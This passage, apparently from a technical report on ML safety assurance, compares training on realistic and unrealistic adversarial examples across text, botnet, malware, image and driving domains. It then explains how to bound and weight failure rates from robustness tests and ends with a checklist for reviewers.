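Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, tested the question directly. They retrained one copy of a classifier on unrealistic alterations and another on the same number of realistic ones, then attacked both with realistic alterations. "Realistic" meant something different in each of their three domains:

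- **Text.** A realistic attack replaces words with synonyms, so "poorly executed comedy" becomes "faintly executed comedy". The unrealistic attack changes letters, as in "pKorly". A spelling checker filtered out 87% of the successful letter changes but only 7% of the successful synonym changes.
- **Botnet traffic.** The classifier looks for hijacked computers in numbers that describe network traffic. These numbers must obey relations, such as total bytes being equal to connections times bytes per connection. The realistic attack, FENCE, obeys them. The unrealistic attack, PGD, is a norm-bounded search, and none of its examples met the constraints.
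- **Malware.** The realistic attack, AIMED, edits a malicious Windows program and runs it to check that it still works. The unrealistic attacks change only the numbers that describe the program to the classifier.

The table shows each classifier's accuracy on realistically altered inputs. The text results are for a synonym attack that neither copy was trained on.

| Task | No adversarial examples | Trained on unrealistic examples | Trained on realistic examples |
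|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 12.2% | 19.6% | 27.5% |
| Offensive tweets | 18.5% | 28.0% | 45.0% |
| News articles | 32.4% | 39.9% | 45.7% |
| Botnet: Neris | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Botnet: Rbot | 84.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Botnet: Virut | 70.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Malware | 76.3% | 75.4–76.8% | 95.2% |

For text, training on unrealistic examples gave 36% to 56% of the benefit of training on realistic ones. It gave the full benefit for botnets and essentially none for malware. Generating four times as many unrealistic examples did not help for text or malware.

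Dyrmishi and colleagues explain the differences by comparing how the two kinds of attack change the same input. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 if two changes point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. It averaged 0.88 to 0.97 for the botnet datasets and about 0.9 for text, but only 0.39 for malware. Both botnet attacks also changed the same feature most, the number of bytes sent from port 443. A classifier that had learned to resist impossible values of that feature could therefore resist possible ones too.

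The size of the changes may also matter, but their direction looks more important. In the malware experiment, the realistic changes were about 2,000 times as large as PGD's. On two of the botnet datasets, FENCE's changes were about four times as large as PGD's, yet training with PGD still gave full protection. Three domains are too few to establish how similar the directions have to be.

All the examples generated by MoEvA2, one of the malware attacks, satisfied the constraints that the researchers had written down, yet training on them did not help. Corner cases that satisfy every constraint in an ODD could be equally useless for training if they are unlike the failures that occur in service.

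The botnet result needs some caution because Dyrmishi and colleagues attacked only botnet traffic, so a detector that labelled all traffic as botnet would also score 100%. They checked ordinary performance with ROC AUC, which measures how well a detector ranks botnet traffic above normal traffic. ROC AUC barely changed after training with PGD, but it can stay the same even if a detector starts to raise more false alarms. For Rbot, ROC AUC was only 63.5%, where guessing gives 50%.

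The main argument for using unrealistic examples is that they are faster to generate. In these experiments, a realistic example took between 3.8 and 22,650 times as long. The highest figure is for AIMED, which has to run each program. If the constraints are simple rules, the extra time can be small. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026) found that making general-purpose attacks respect the properties of tabular data added little to the total time. The constrained attacks also changed the inputs in a considerably different pattern, so developers can't assume that unconstrained examples will be an adequate substitute.

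### On and off the data manifold

A greyscale image of 28 × 28 pixels consists of 784 numbers, but images of printed letters differ in far fewer ways, such as font, size, slant and position. The possible letter images therefore form a thin, curved surface, called the data manifold, within the 784-dimensional space. Moving along the manifold turns one plausible letter into another, but leaving it adds patterns that no printed letter would have.

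Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, made letter images from 1,000 fonts by shifting, rotating, stretching and slanting them. Because they knew how each image was made, they knew the manifold the images lay on. Norm-bounded attacks moved images off this manifold in directions almost perpendicular to it. They could also find failures on the manifold by searching over these transformations.

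Training on the on-manifold failures made the classifier more accurate on ordinary test images, especially when it had few images to learn from. When trained on the off-manifold failures, it needed roughly 1.5 to 2 times as many images to match the accuracy of normal training, because it also had to learn to handle noise patterns unrelated to the task.

The benefit of on-manifold training depended on how well the researchers could describe the manifold. When they approximated it with generative models, the benefit remained significant for handwritten characters but diminished for pictures of clothing. Using transformations known to preserve the label, such as small rotations, restored the benefit in both cases.

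A more recent experiment found a large advantage for on-manifold examples. Zhou, He and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Latent Prior Bias in Detectors for Generalizable AIGC Image Detection*, trained detectors to distinguish photographs from images made by one generator, Stable Diffusion 1.4. The detectors did much worse on images from other generators. Zhou and colleagues then adjusted the random noise from which Stable Diffusion starts each image until the detector mistook the result for a photograph. They added 6,000 of these images to the training data. For comparison, they trained the same network on images with norm-bounded pixel changes, which Stable Diffusion could not have produced.

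| Adversarial examples in training | Average accuracy across eight generators |
|---|---|
| None | 79.2% |
| Pixel changes (nine settings) | 81.8–83.5% |
| Changes to the generator's starting noise | 94.6% |

The comparison between the two kinds of adversarial example is fair because both used the same network. Pixel changes gave a smaller gain, and some of it may have come from the network rather than the examples, because the baseline detector had fewer trainable parts.

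On-manifold inputs are not quite the same as feasible inputs, because developers can only estimate the manifold from data they already have. If they keep only on-manifold failures for retraining, they may discard failures that occur in rare but feasible conditions, just as an automated validator can.

### From synthetic changes to natural ones

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 classifiers under 213 conditions to study whether those robust to artificial changes are also robust to natural ones. The artificial changes included blur, simulated weather and norm-bounded attacks. The natural ones used unaltered images from other sources, such as video frames and a newly collected version of the original test set.

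Better classifiers tend to do better on every test, so Taori and colleagues used a measure that allows for this, called effective robustness:

ρ = acc₂ − β(acc₁)

Effective robustness is acc₂ − β(acc₁), where acc₁ is a classifier's accuracy on the standard test, acc₂ is its accuracy on the changed images, and β(acc₁) is the accuracy on the changed images expected of a normally trained classifier with the same acc₁. Effective robustness to natural changes in the newly collected test set had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness to image corruptions, and −0.05 with robustness to norm-bounded attacks.

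There were exceptions. When nearby video frames differed slightly, classifiers trained against norm-bounded attacks did better than their ordinary accuracy would predict, by an average of 6.7 percentage points on one dataset and 4.9 on another. But their ordinary accuracy was lower, so on the worst frames they were still 8.5 and 0.7 points less accurate than the same type of network trained normally. One classifier trained this way did improve on drawings, sculptures and other renditions of objects, by 5.7 points. Only training on larger and more diverse datasets helped broadly across the natural changes, and it did not always work.

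Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion for road scenes in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* They tested models that identify what each pixel shows, on artificially distorted images and on real photographs taken in bad weather or at night. Average scores on the two kinds of image had a correlation of 0.759. The correlation was 0.867 for snow, but only 0.349 for fog and 0.270 between artificial brightness changes and real night scenes.

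The two studies contradict each other less than they seem to. Agnihotri and colleagues correlated raw scores, which rise together when one model is better overall than another. Taori and colleagues removed that effect, and their natural changes included little bad weather.

Neither correlation shows that retraining on artificial changes would help. Taori and colleagues found that scores on blurred or brightened images were among the better predictors of performance on new datasets, yet classifiers trained on such images gained no substantial effective robustness on those datasets. A developer could reasonably use artificial snow to choose between models and still find that training on it does not improve performance on real snow.

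### Driving scenes with no safe response

Researchers who train driving programs often generate scenes in which another vehicle tries to cause a crash. *FREA* (2024) pointed out that these scenes typically end in collisions that no driver could avoid. Such scenes may well be possible, since real drivers do swerve into the car beside them, so experiments with them are only indirect evidence about inputs that cannot occur.

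*From Attacks to Curricula* (Mei, Nie and colleagues, 2026) explains why unsolvable scenes make poor training material. The driving program learns by trial and error from a score that penalises collisions. If every action ends in a collision, they all get similarly bad scores, and the program can't learn which was better. It may instead become too cautious in general.

Mei and colleagues retrained a scene generator to favour scenes that a rule-based expert driver could survive. The number of unsolvable scenes fell from 606 to 20, while the average minimum time to collision stayed at about 0.58 seconds. The complete method needed up to 40.6% fewer training steps than a baseline. But only about 4% of the original scenes were unsolvable, and the method also changed how scenes were selected for training, so removing the unsolvable ones may explain little of that reduction.

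In *ScenePilot*, Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the generators ChatScene and ScenePilot as sources of training scenes. ChatScene produced more moments at which neither braking nor steering could prevent a collision, which ScenePilot was designed to avoid. They trained the same driving program on scenes from each generator and tested it on about 40 scenes in each of eight traffic situations, using routes kept out of training.

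| Situation | Collisions before | After ChatScene | After ScenePilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane changing | 77.5% | 55.0% | 12.5% |
| Unprotected left turn | 85.0% | 40.0% | 7.5% |
| Obstacle on a straight road | 95.0% | 5.0% | 20.0% |
| Obstacle while turning | 85.0% | 2.5% | 17.5% |
| Other four situations | 85.0% | 1.3% | 0% |
| **Average** | **85.4%** | **13.4%** | **7.2%** |

Training on ChatScene's scenes removed most of the collisions, so the unsolvable moments in them did not prevent learning. ScenePilot's advantage comes entirely from lane changes and left turns. In the other six situations combined, the program trained on ChatScene had about 5 collisions in 240 scenes, compared with 15 for the program trained on ScenePilot. The two generators also differ in other ways, and the test scenes were generated too, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of unsolvable scenes.

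Evidence from real traffic is thinner. In *SEAL*, Stoler, Navarro and colleagues (2024) reported that training on more realistic scenes improved a driving program's success by more than 20%, including in real-world scenarios. *Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) reported that a retrained program's robustness carried over to 2,700 real images. But recorded images don't change with the car's actions, so they can't show whether it would have avoided a collision.

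### How retraining can make a model worse

A model has limited training data and a limited number of parameters, so it may fit feasible inputs less closely if it also has to fit infeasible ones. Stutz and colleagues needed extra data, which is one sign of this. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a literature review, also lists the difficulty of balancing robustness with ordinary accuracy as a key limitation of adversarial training.

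Retraining can also teach a model to ignore a useful signal. Suppose developers take a model that estimates the remaining life of an aircraft part and retrain it to ignore the brief temperature jumps that norm-bounded tests produce. The model may then respond less to a fast but genuine rise in temperature that indicates wear.

Zhou and colleagues saw a loss of this kind even with on-manifold examples. After retraining, the average accuracy of one of their detectors across the eight generators rose from 70.2% to 74.1%, but its accuracy on images from the generator it had originally trained on fell from 99.3% to 84.1%. The researchers believe the detectors had relied on traces of the starting noise, which helped with that generator but not with most others.

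How developers retrain the model affects how much accuracy it loses, if any. Zhou and colleagues found that accuracy on the original generator's images fell from 95.9% to 89.7% when they adjusted all of a larger network, but rose to 97.5% when they trained only a small set of added values.

Training on feasible failures can also reduce ordinary performance. The Virut detector's ROC AUC fell from 80.0% to 71.9% after training on FENCE's realistic examples, and to 78.8% after training on PGD's unrealistic ones. Developers therefore need to check ordinary performance after any retraining.

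### Comparing models retrained with and without infeasible failures

Since the effect varies so much between tasks, developers have to measure it on their own component. They should set aside some feasible corner cases that no version of the model will train on. Real recordings are best. Failures from the generator that produced the training inputs are a poor substitute, because the model may have learned that generator's quirks. Developers should also split the data by flight, place or original photograph, because the test partly measures memory if the training data and the held-out set contain different foggy versions of the same photograph.

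They can then train three versions from the same starting point, with the same number of training steps.

| Version | Added to the original training data |
|---|---|
| A | Feasible failures |
| B | Feasible failures and infeasible failures |
| C | Feasible failures and additional feasible examples, as many as B has infeasible ones |

Comparing A with B shows whether the infeasible failures help. Comparing B with C shows whether feasible examples would have helped more, which matters if developers can obtain them at a reasonable cost. Training results vary by chance, so each version needs several runs with different random starting values. A small trial is a sensible first step because, in the experiments by Dyrmishi and colleagues, adding more unrealistic examples did not help in the cases where training on them had failed.

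When comparing two versions, A and B, developers should test both on the same held-out inputs. Inputs that both get right or both get wrong don't affect the difference in error rate, so developers only need to count the inputs that only one version gets wrong. If A alone gets b inputs wrong, B alone gets c wrong, and there are n inputs in total, switching from A to B changes the error rate by (c − b)/n. For independent inputs, the 95% interval extends about 1.96√(b + c)/n on either side. The following numbers are invented for illustration.

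| Held-out inputs | n | Only A wrong | Only B wrong | Change in error rate from A to B | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feasible corner cases | 2,000 | 50 | 20 | −1.5 points | −2.3 to −0.7 |
| Ordinary inputs | 20,000 | 28 | 32 | +0.02 points | −0.06 to +0.10 |

Here, training on the infeasible failures clearly helped with feasible corner cases and had no detectable effect on ordinary inputs. But ordinary inputs are so much more common that even a tiny loss on them could outweigh the gain. If one input in 1,000 is a corner case, version B avoids about 15 corner-case errors per million inputs and adds about 200 ordinary ones. Version B therefore reduces total harm only if corner-case errors are on average more than about 13 times as harmful as ordinary errors.

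At the unfavourable ends of the intervals, version B avoids only 7 corner-case errors per million inputs and adds about 960 ordinary ones, so the break-even ratio is about 140. If the safety assessment rates a corner-case error as 200 times as harmful as an ordinary one, developers can justify keeping the infeasible failures. If the rating is 10 times, they should leave those failures out. For ratios in between, they need more held-out data. Until they have it, version A is the better default because they cannot yet justify the infeasible examples in version B.

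Developers should set the harm ratio before they see the results. They should compare the versions condition by condition, because the 50 repaired cases might all be in fog and the 20 new failures all in low sun. An average improvement does not justify a new severe failure in a condition that version A handled correctly. If developers repeat the comparison after each round of retraining, they will gradually fit their choices to the held-out cases, so they need an unused test set for the final decision.

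## Calculating and stating what the results show about operational safety

When analysts use the passes and failures from a robustness campaign to state how safe a component is in service, the easiest mistake is to count feasible and infeasible tests together. Suppose testers run 1,000 tests on a component, of which 600 are feasible corner cases and 400 are infeasible inputs that no credible fault or attack could deliver. The developers then repair the component, and the testers rerun the tests.

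| Tests | Number | Failures before the repair | Failures after the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infeasible | 400 | 80 (20%) | 8 (2%) |
| Feasible | 600 | 6 (1%) | 12 (2%) |
| **All** | **1,000** | **86 (8.6%)** | **20 (2%)** |

Judged by the total, the repair removed 77% of the failures. But the number of failures in conditions that can occur has doubled.

Some of that increase could be chance. If the two versions were equally good on feasible corner cases in general, a change at least as one-sided as six new failures with none of the six old ones fixed would have a probability of about 3%. With twelve new failures and all six old ones fixed, the probability would be about 24%. Testers should therefore report which test results changed, as well as how many tests failed.

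Separate counts for feasible and infeasible tests are only as accurate as the judgments about which tests are feasible. Suppose 10 of the 80 infeasible tests that failed before the repair were really feasible. Those 10 are 1% of all the tests, but counting them as feasible raises the failure rate on feasible tests from 1% to 2.6% (16 of 610).

### Bounds from a limited number of tests

Suppose a later version passes all 600 feasible tests. Its failure probability could still be above zero. If each test fails independently with probability p, the chance of n passes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

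(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

For 600 tests with no failures, the bound is 0.5%. If the testers also count 400 passes on infeasible cases, n becomes 1,000 and the bound falls to 0.3%, although they have learned nothing more about conditions the component will meet. Failures raise the bound to about 4.7/n after one and 6.3/n after two, and 12 failures in 600 tests give about 3.2%.

The bound applies to service only if testers draw each test independently from the operational profile, which is the probability of each kind of input in service. Deliberately chosen corner cases do not meet this condition. If the testers drew the 600 cases at random from a defined set of feasible corner cases, the bound applies to that set. If they picked the cases by hand or with a search program, the bound does not apply to any inputs beyond those tested.

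A machine-learning model can fail on an unremarkable input that happens to lie near the border between two classes. Tests at the corners of the domain never try such inputs, so passing these tests does not show that the model will do at least as well in ordinary operation. That inference may hold for some components, where corner cases are harder than ordinary inputs.

Tests can also be dependent in less obvious ways, such as when they share source photographs. Suppose the 600 tests are images made from 60 photographs, each shown in ten kinds of weather. If all ten versions of a photograph tend to pass or fail together, the 600 tests give about as much evidence as 60 independent ones, and the bound is 5%.

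Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, add that the test equipment must reproduce the real environment and that the check for whether a test passed must be correct. If the check recognises only 80% of failures, the bound for 600 tests rises from 0.5% to about 0.6%. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) points out that life testing of hardware also rests on assumptions, including a random or nearly random sample, and describes the difficulty of applying such methods to neural networks.

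Testers can calculate in advance how many tests they need. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, gives a formula for showing that a failure probability is below a required limit p₀ when the developers expect it to be p:

n ≥ (z₁₋α √(p(1 − p)) + z₁₋β √(p₀(1 − p₀)))² / (p − p₀)²

Here α is the acceptable chance of rejecting a component that is as good as the developers expect, and β is the acceptable chance of approving one whose failure rate is at the limit. The z values come from the normal distribution and are both 1.645 if each chance is 5%. For a limit of 1% and an expected failure rate of 0.5%, the formula gives about 3,100 tests, and the component passes if it fails no more than 22 of them. For a limit of 0.01% and an expected rate of 0.005%, the formula gives about 315,000 tests.

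### Weighting failures by how often conditions occur

Even careful testers can get different failure rates for the same component if they test different mixtures of conditions. In Wiesbrock's example, a classifier recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures an accuracy of 94%, and one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so its accuracy there would be 90.7%.

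Either tester could have reached that figure by weighting the results for cats and dogs by their real shares, but the estimate would have been less precise. The first tester's 100 dogs would have to represent 43% of the animals, so the 95% interval would be about 3.1 percentage points either side, compared with about 1.8 for 1,000 representative images.

The same calculation works for any set of regions that together make up the domain. If wᵢ is the probability that an input in service falls in region i, and pᵢ is the component's failure rate there, then

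P(failure) = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ

An infeasible region has a weight of zero. The table gives an invented example with three feasible regions.

| Region | Probability in service | Failure rate | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conditions | 0.989 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Edge cases | 0.010 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Corner cases | 0.001 | 0.2 | 0.0002 |
| **Total** | **1** | | **0.0004** |

The rarest region accounts for half of the total failure rate. Halving the failure rate in that region would reduce the total as much as eliminating every failure in ordinary conditions. Yet a random sample of 1,000 inputs from service has a 37% chance of containing no corner cases. A test set with equal numbers from each region would include many corner cases, but its overall failure rate would be 7%, about 175 times the rate in service. Testers can avoid both problems by testing each region separately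 and combining the results with the formula.

The choice of regions also matters, because a region that is too broad can hide a serious weakness. Wiesbrock recommends dividing the domain until the failure rate is likely to be the same throughout each region, though he admits that this is hardly possible to do systematically. In one of his examples, a train must fail to detect no more than one in 100 million people on the track. It fails to detect one in 10 billion light-skinned people and one in 50 million dark-skinned people. If the two groups are equally common, the average is about one in 100 million, which meets the requirement even though dark-skinned people face 200 times the risk. He concludes that the requirement has to hold for each group.

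Failure rates can also be much higher for particular places or operators than they are overall. A total failure rate of 0.04% may be acceptable across a fleet, but if all the corner cases arise at one high-altitude airport, crews based there face a failure rate closer to 20%.

### Uncertainty in the weights

The weights and failure rates are estimates. In the example, the weight of the corner-case region might come from 10 occurrences in 10,000 recorded take-offs, which gives a 95% interval of about 0.0005 to 0.0018. Its failure rate might come from 10 failures in 50 tests, which gives a 95% interval of about 10% to 34%. The total failure rate is about 0.00025 if both values are at the low ends of their intervals, and about 0.0008 if both are at the high ends.

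Ordinary conditions can be an even larger source of uncertainty, because they have nearly all the weight. Testers need about 30,000 ordinary tests without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate there is below 0.0001. With only 600 failure-free tests, they can show only that it is below 0.005, so ordinary conditions could add about 0.005 to the total, which is about 12 times the whole estimate. Testers who run only corner cases therefore cannot support an estimate for operation as a whole.

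When usage records are few, testers can calculate a range for each weight. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), which assesses systems made of several language models, uses a method called the imprecise Dirichlet model. If mₖ of M recorded uses fell in region k, the expected weight lies between

mₖ/(M + s) and (mₖ + s)/(M + s)

where s sets how much influence prior opinion has, and is usually 1 or 2. Suppose none of 500 recorded take-offs was in the corner-case region. With s = 2, its weight is between 0 and 0.4%. At a failure rate of 20%, the region could then contribute up to 0.0008, so a region missing from the records may still matter more than everything else in the table.

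Weights also change. If an airline adds routes to high-altitude airports, the failure rate in each region stays the same but the overall rate rises. Developers should therefore publish the results for each region, so that every operator can apply its own weights.

### Published reliability assessments

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) tried this weighting on real classifiers in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*. They divided the possible inputs into small cells, each narrower than the smallest distance between two examples with different labels, so that a single label should be correct throughout each cell. They estimated each cell's weight by smoothing over the available data, and its failure rate by running the classifier on random inputs from the cell. They then multiplied each cell's weight by its failure rate and added up the results.

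The researchers' simplest task, which Siemens Mobility had set as a public challenge, was to classify points on a square. They divided the square into 62,500 cells. For images, they compressed each one to 8 or 16 numbers and evaluated only the most heavily weighted cells.

| Task | Error on the test set | Average over cells, unweighted | Estimate with operational weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points on a square | 1.8% | 0.3% | 0.5% |
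| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 2.4% | 10.7% | 3.7% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 8.5% | 23.8% | 23.4% |

The estimate is higher than the test error for both image tasks because it includes slightly altered images, on which the classifiers made more mistakes. The weights hardly matter for photographs, but they matter a lot for digits, where the classifier did much better in common cells than in rare ones.

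The estimate for the square is lower than the test error, which is odd if the test points came from the same distribution. Zhao and colleagues take the low cell averages as a sign that the classifier is robust, but the averages may be low partly because of how they labelled cells without data. In those cells, they took the classifier's own most common answer as correct, so a cell in which the classifier is always wrong counts as perfect. They acknowledge that this is a strong assumption if the classifier performs very badly in some regions. It is a particular problem for corner cases, which are the conditions most likely to lack data.

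Either the published confidence bound or the label on the variance column also needs correcting. For the square, the estimate is 0.4891% and the 97.5% upper bound is 0.4899%. That bound equals the estimate plus 1.96 times the listed variance, but the paper's formula uses the square root of the variance. Either the column lists standard deviations, or the bound should be about 0.9%.

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) developed the model further in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*. They observe that when cells are small, few correspond to physically plausible images, and even fewer to images that can occur in a given application. For simplicity, they do not separate feasible cells from infeasible ones. Smoothing can give an infeasible cell a positive weight if it lies close to recorded data, so its failures count toward the total.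 A tester whose ODD includes constraints could set the weights of infeasible cells to zero and rescale the others.

They also compared ordinary classifiers with ones trained against norm-bounded attacks. On the small photographs, this training raised the test error from 8.5% to 16.3% but lowered the estimated failure probability. The estimate treats all pixel changes within a cell as equally likely, so the gain may be largely on noise that no camera would produce. A developer who relied on the estimate alone might choose the classifier that makes almost twice as many mistakes on unaltered photographs.

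Later researchers extended the approach to language models, for instance in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025). *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) describes an evaluation in which GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading tasks and 55.2% on another. A user with 80% easier tasks and 20% harder ones could expect about 84% correct answers, compared with about 62% if those proportions were reversed. Nobody had measured how often real users have each kind of task, so the task weights in that evaluation were illustrative.

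### What coverage shows

Stefani and colleagues call their coverage measure an "exercising criterion" and regard it as necessary but not sufficient for safety. They compare it with a model of conventional software testing, in which a test reveals a fault only if it runs the faulty code, the fault disturbs the program's internal state, and the disturbance reaches the output. Covering a region meets only the first condition.

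If a component fails on 20% of the inputs in a region, a single random test there has an 80% chance of passing. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate in a region is below 1%, testers need about 300 random tests there with no failures. Doing this for each of the 76,416 combinations that the VerticalCAS study retained would take about 23 million tests.

Passing one test in every region also provides little evidence about the failure rate in service. Suppose one region accounts for 10% of operation. At 95% confidence, a single pass there is compatible with any failure rate up to 95%, so the component could fail on 9.5% of all inputs despite full coverage and no failed tests.

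In *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025), Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues make the same objection to coverage targets for self-driving cars. They also question whether finding more faults always makes a system safer. In a study of large IBM systems, more than 60% of the faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation. Removing many such faults may improve safety less than removing one that causes a failure every five years.

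They compare two ways to spend t tests on finding a single fault. If the fault affects a share q of inputs in service, random tests from the operational profile miss it with probability (1 − q)ᵗ. If testers instead run tᵢ tests in each region i, and each test there has a probability dᵢ of revealing the fault, they miss it with probability

(1 − d₁)^t₁ × (1 − d₂)^t₂ × … × (1 − dₖ)^tₖ

Suppose that the failures in each region of the earlier example come from one fault, and the testers can run 600 tests. Random tests have an 11% chance of finding the fault in the corner-case region, while 200 tests in each region are virtually certain to find it. For the fault in ordinary conditions, random tests have a 6% chance and 200 tests in each region have only a 2% chance. The best allocation of tests therefore depends on where the faults are.

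### Failure rates from a simulator

Most corner-case tests run in a simulator, so they measure failure rates only in the simulator. In the same 2025 paper, Zhao and colleagues propose checking the simulator against a smaller number of real tests. In their invented example, a car has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). They require at least 95% confidence that the two estimates differ by less than 2 percentage points. The calculation gives only 83%, so the simulator fails the check. An improved version produces 58 near misses in 2,000 scenarios (2.9%) and passes.

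The developers then simulate 50,000 scenarios and get a failure rate of 2.83%, plus or minus 0.15 points. That interval covers only the uncertainty about the simulator's failure rate. The road data alone are compatible with a real rate anywhere from about 1.8% to 5%, and further simulation can't narrow that range. A tolerance of 2 points is also useless for rare failures, because if the real rate is 0.04%, a simulator that never produces a failure would pass.

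The paper acknowledges that two similar rates may come from different failures. It also suggests treating the two kinds of error differently, because a simulated failure that never occurs on the road may be tolerable, but a real hazard that does not appear in simulation could be catastrophic.

### From component failure to harm

Some of a component's wrong outputs are dangerous and others are only a nuisance, so its failure rate is not an accident rate. If a component reads a red traffic light as green, the car may drive into crossing traffic, but if it reads green as red, the car usually just stops unnecessarily. A total that combines both kinds of error cannot show whether a repair made the car safer.

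The rate also depends on what counts as one input. A failure rate of 0.0004 means four failures in 10,000 take-offs if the component makes one decision per take-off. If it processes ten camera images a second, the same rate means about 14 wrong outputs an hour.

Systems often ignore brief errors, for example by reacting only when the model gives the same result for several images in a row. If a model misses an obstacle in 1% of images and the misses are independent, the chance of five misses in a row is one in 10 billion. But consecutive images usually show the same obstacle in the same conditions, such as fog. If the model misses the obstacle in 90% of images under those conditions, the chance of five misses in a row is 59%. This protection is most likely to fail in corner cases.

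Dong and colleagues connect component errors to accidents in their study of an underwater vehicle that inspects pipelines and cables. They first list the properties the mission needs, such as no collisions and a safe distance from equipment. They then use a hazard and operability study, a structured review of how each property could fail and what would follow, to draw a fault tree, which shows the combinations of smaller failures that lead to an accident. Engineers can start from a tolerable accident rate and work back through the tree to the failure rate that each component can be allowed.

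Suppose the tolerable rate of collisions is one in a million missions, and a collision requires both the camera component and a sonar to miss an obstacle. If the sonar misses an obstacle on one mission in a thousand and the two fail independently, the camera component can also fail on up to one mission in a thousand without exceeding the tolerable rate. If a single cause can disable both, that cause must occur on fewer than one in a million missions, however good each sensor is on its own.

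Schnitzer and colleagues warn that fixed thresholds for component measurements can give false confidence, because their effect on the whole system may be unclear. They want a team of specialists to judge this evidence. Accidents can also happen when every component meets its requirements, so even a perfect component would not prove that a system is safe. Bloomfield and Rushby attribute many serious failures at least partly to unexpected interactions between components, with the Boeing 737 MAX as one example.

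### Why testing alone cannot support very high confidence

Airliners must be safe enough that no catastrophic failure is expected during the entire service life of all aircraft of a type. Bloomfield and Rushby translate this into a rate of about one failure per billion hours. If a system runs for n hours without a failure and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it will run for another n hours without one is only about 50%. Even 50% confidence in a billion hours without failure would therefore take about a billion hours of testing, or roughly 115,000 years. With 1,000 copies running continuously, it would still take more than a century.

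The argument is older than modern machine learning. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, concluded that statistical methods could not establish such rates for conventional software, including fault-tolerant software. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise called the reliability levels that anyone can justify scientifically "relatively modest".

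Yet regulators do approve aircraft software, because engineers examine its design and construction as well as testing it. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, if this examination makes engineers 95% confident that the software has no faults, n hours without a failure justify expecting another 10n hours without one. The first aircraft of a type might fly 100,000 hours in their first year, so 10,000 hours of testing without a failure would be enough. The hours flown that year are then evidence for the next year, when more aircraft are flying. The method depends on future operation resembling past operation, and on engineers investigating every significant failure.

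This reasoning is hard to apply to an ML component because nobody can inspect a trained network and show why it should contain no faults. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore prefer to trust the component as little as possible and surround it with simpler systems that engineers can verify. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) also assesses checks during operation as a way to reduce risk and recommends new certification processes for AI.

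A mathematical proof can cover every state in a model, which no number of tests could do. Julian and Kochenderfer's analysis of the VerticalCAS networks does this, but engineers still need evidence that real flights satisfy the model's assumptions.

Testing alone can support less demanding claims. Testers need about 3,000 independent tests without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. Showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million, which may be practical in a fast simulator if the simulator and the operational profile are accurate enough.

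### Two statements about the same campaign

After the repair in the opening example, a developer could write:

> The component passed 98% of 1,000 robustness tests, including corner cases. The latest repair reduced failures by 77%. The component is therefore robust throughout its operational design domain.

Both figures are correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow. The 98% includes 400 inputs that cannot occur, and all of the improvement is on those inputs. The tests also cover selected corner cases, not the whole domain. A defensible statement would be:

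Testers ran version 2 of the component on 600 feasible corner cases. It gave a wrong output on 12 of them (2%), compared with 6 (1%) for version 1. These percentages do not estimate the failure rate in service, because the testers selected the cases for difficulty instead of drawing them from the operational profile. The testers excluded another 400 inputs as infeasible and recorded a reason for each. Developers should explain the new failures before they release version 2.

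This statement is less reassuring, but a reviewer can act on it. To make a claim about performance in service, the developers need a second set of tests. If version 2 passed on all of 30,000 inputs drawn independently from the operational profile, they could add that, with 95% confidence, it fails on fewer than one input in 10,000 under that profile. The claim would no longer be justified if they retrained the model or if the profile changed substantially.

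### A reviewer's checklist

1. Does every exclusion have a written reason, with evidence that fits it? Exclusions that someone added after seeing the results need the closest look. The reviewer should recalculate the failure rate with the doubtful ones restored.
2. Are there separate counts of tests and failures for feasible and infeasible inputs, before and after each repair? A single pass rate is not enough.
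3. How many valid tests did the automated validator discard, and in which conditions? Somebody should have inspected a sample of the discarded tests from each condition, especially the rare ones.
4. How did the testers choose the tests? Any confidence bound for service requires random draws from the operational profile. Many variants of a few originals do not count as many independent tests.
5. Where do the operational weights come from? The answer should name the records, the period and the fleet, and give a range for each weight. The reviewer should check whether the conclusion survives at the unfavourable end.
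6. What is the failure rate in each region, and how many tests support it? Coverage figures do not answer this question. Ordinary conditions need enough tests too.
7. What happens to inputs outside the domain? The tests should go through the whole component and its monitors, include credible sensor faults, and show how many feasible inputs the system wrongly rejects.
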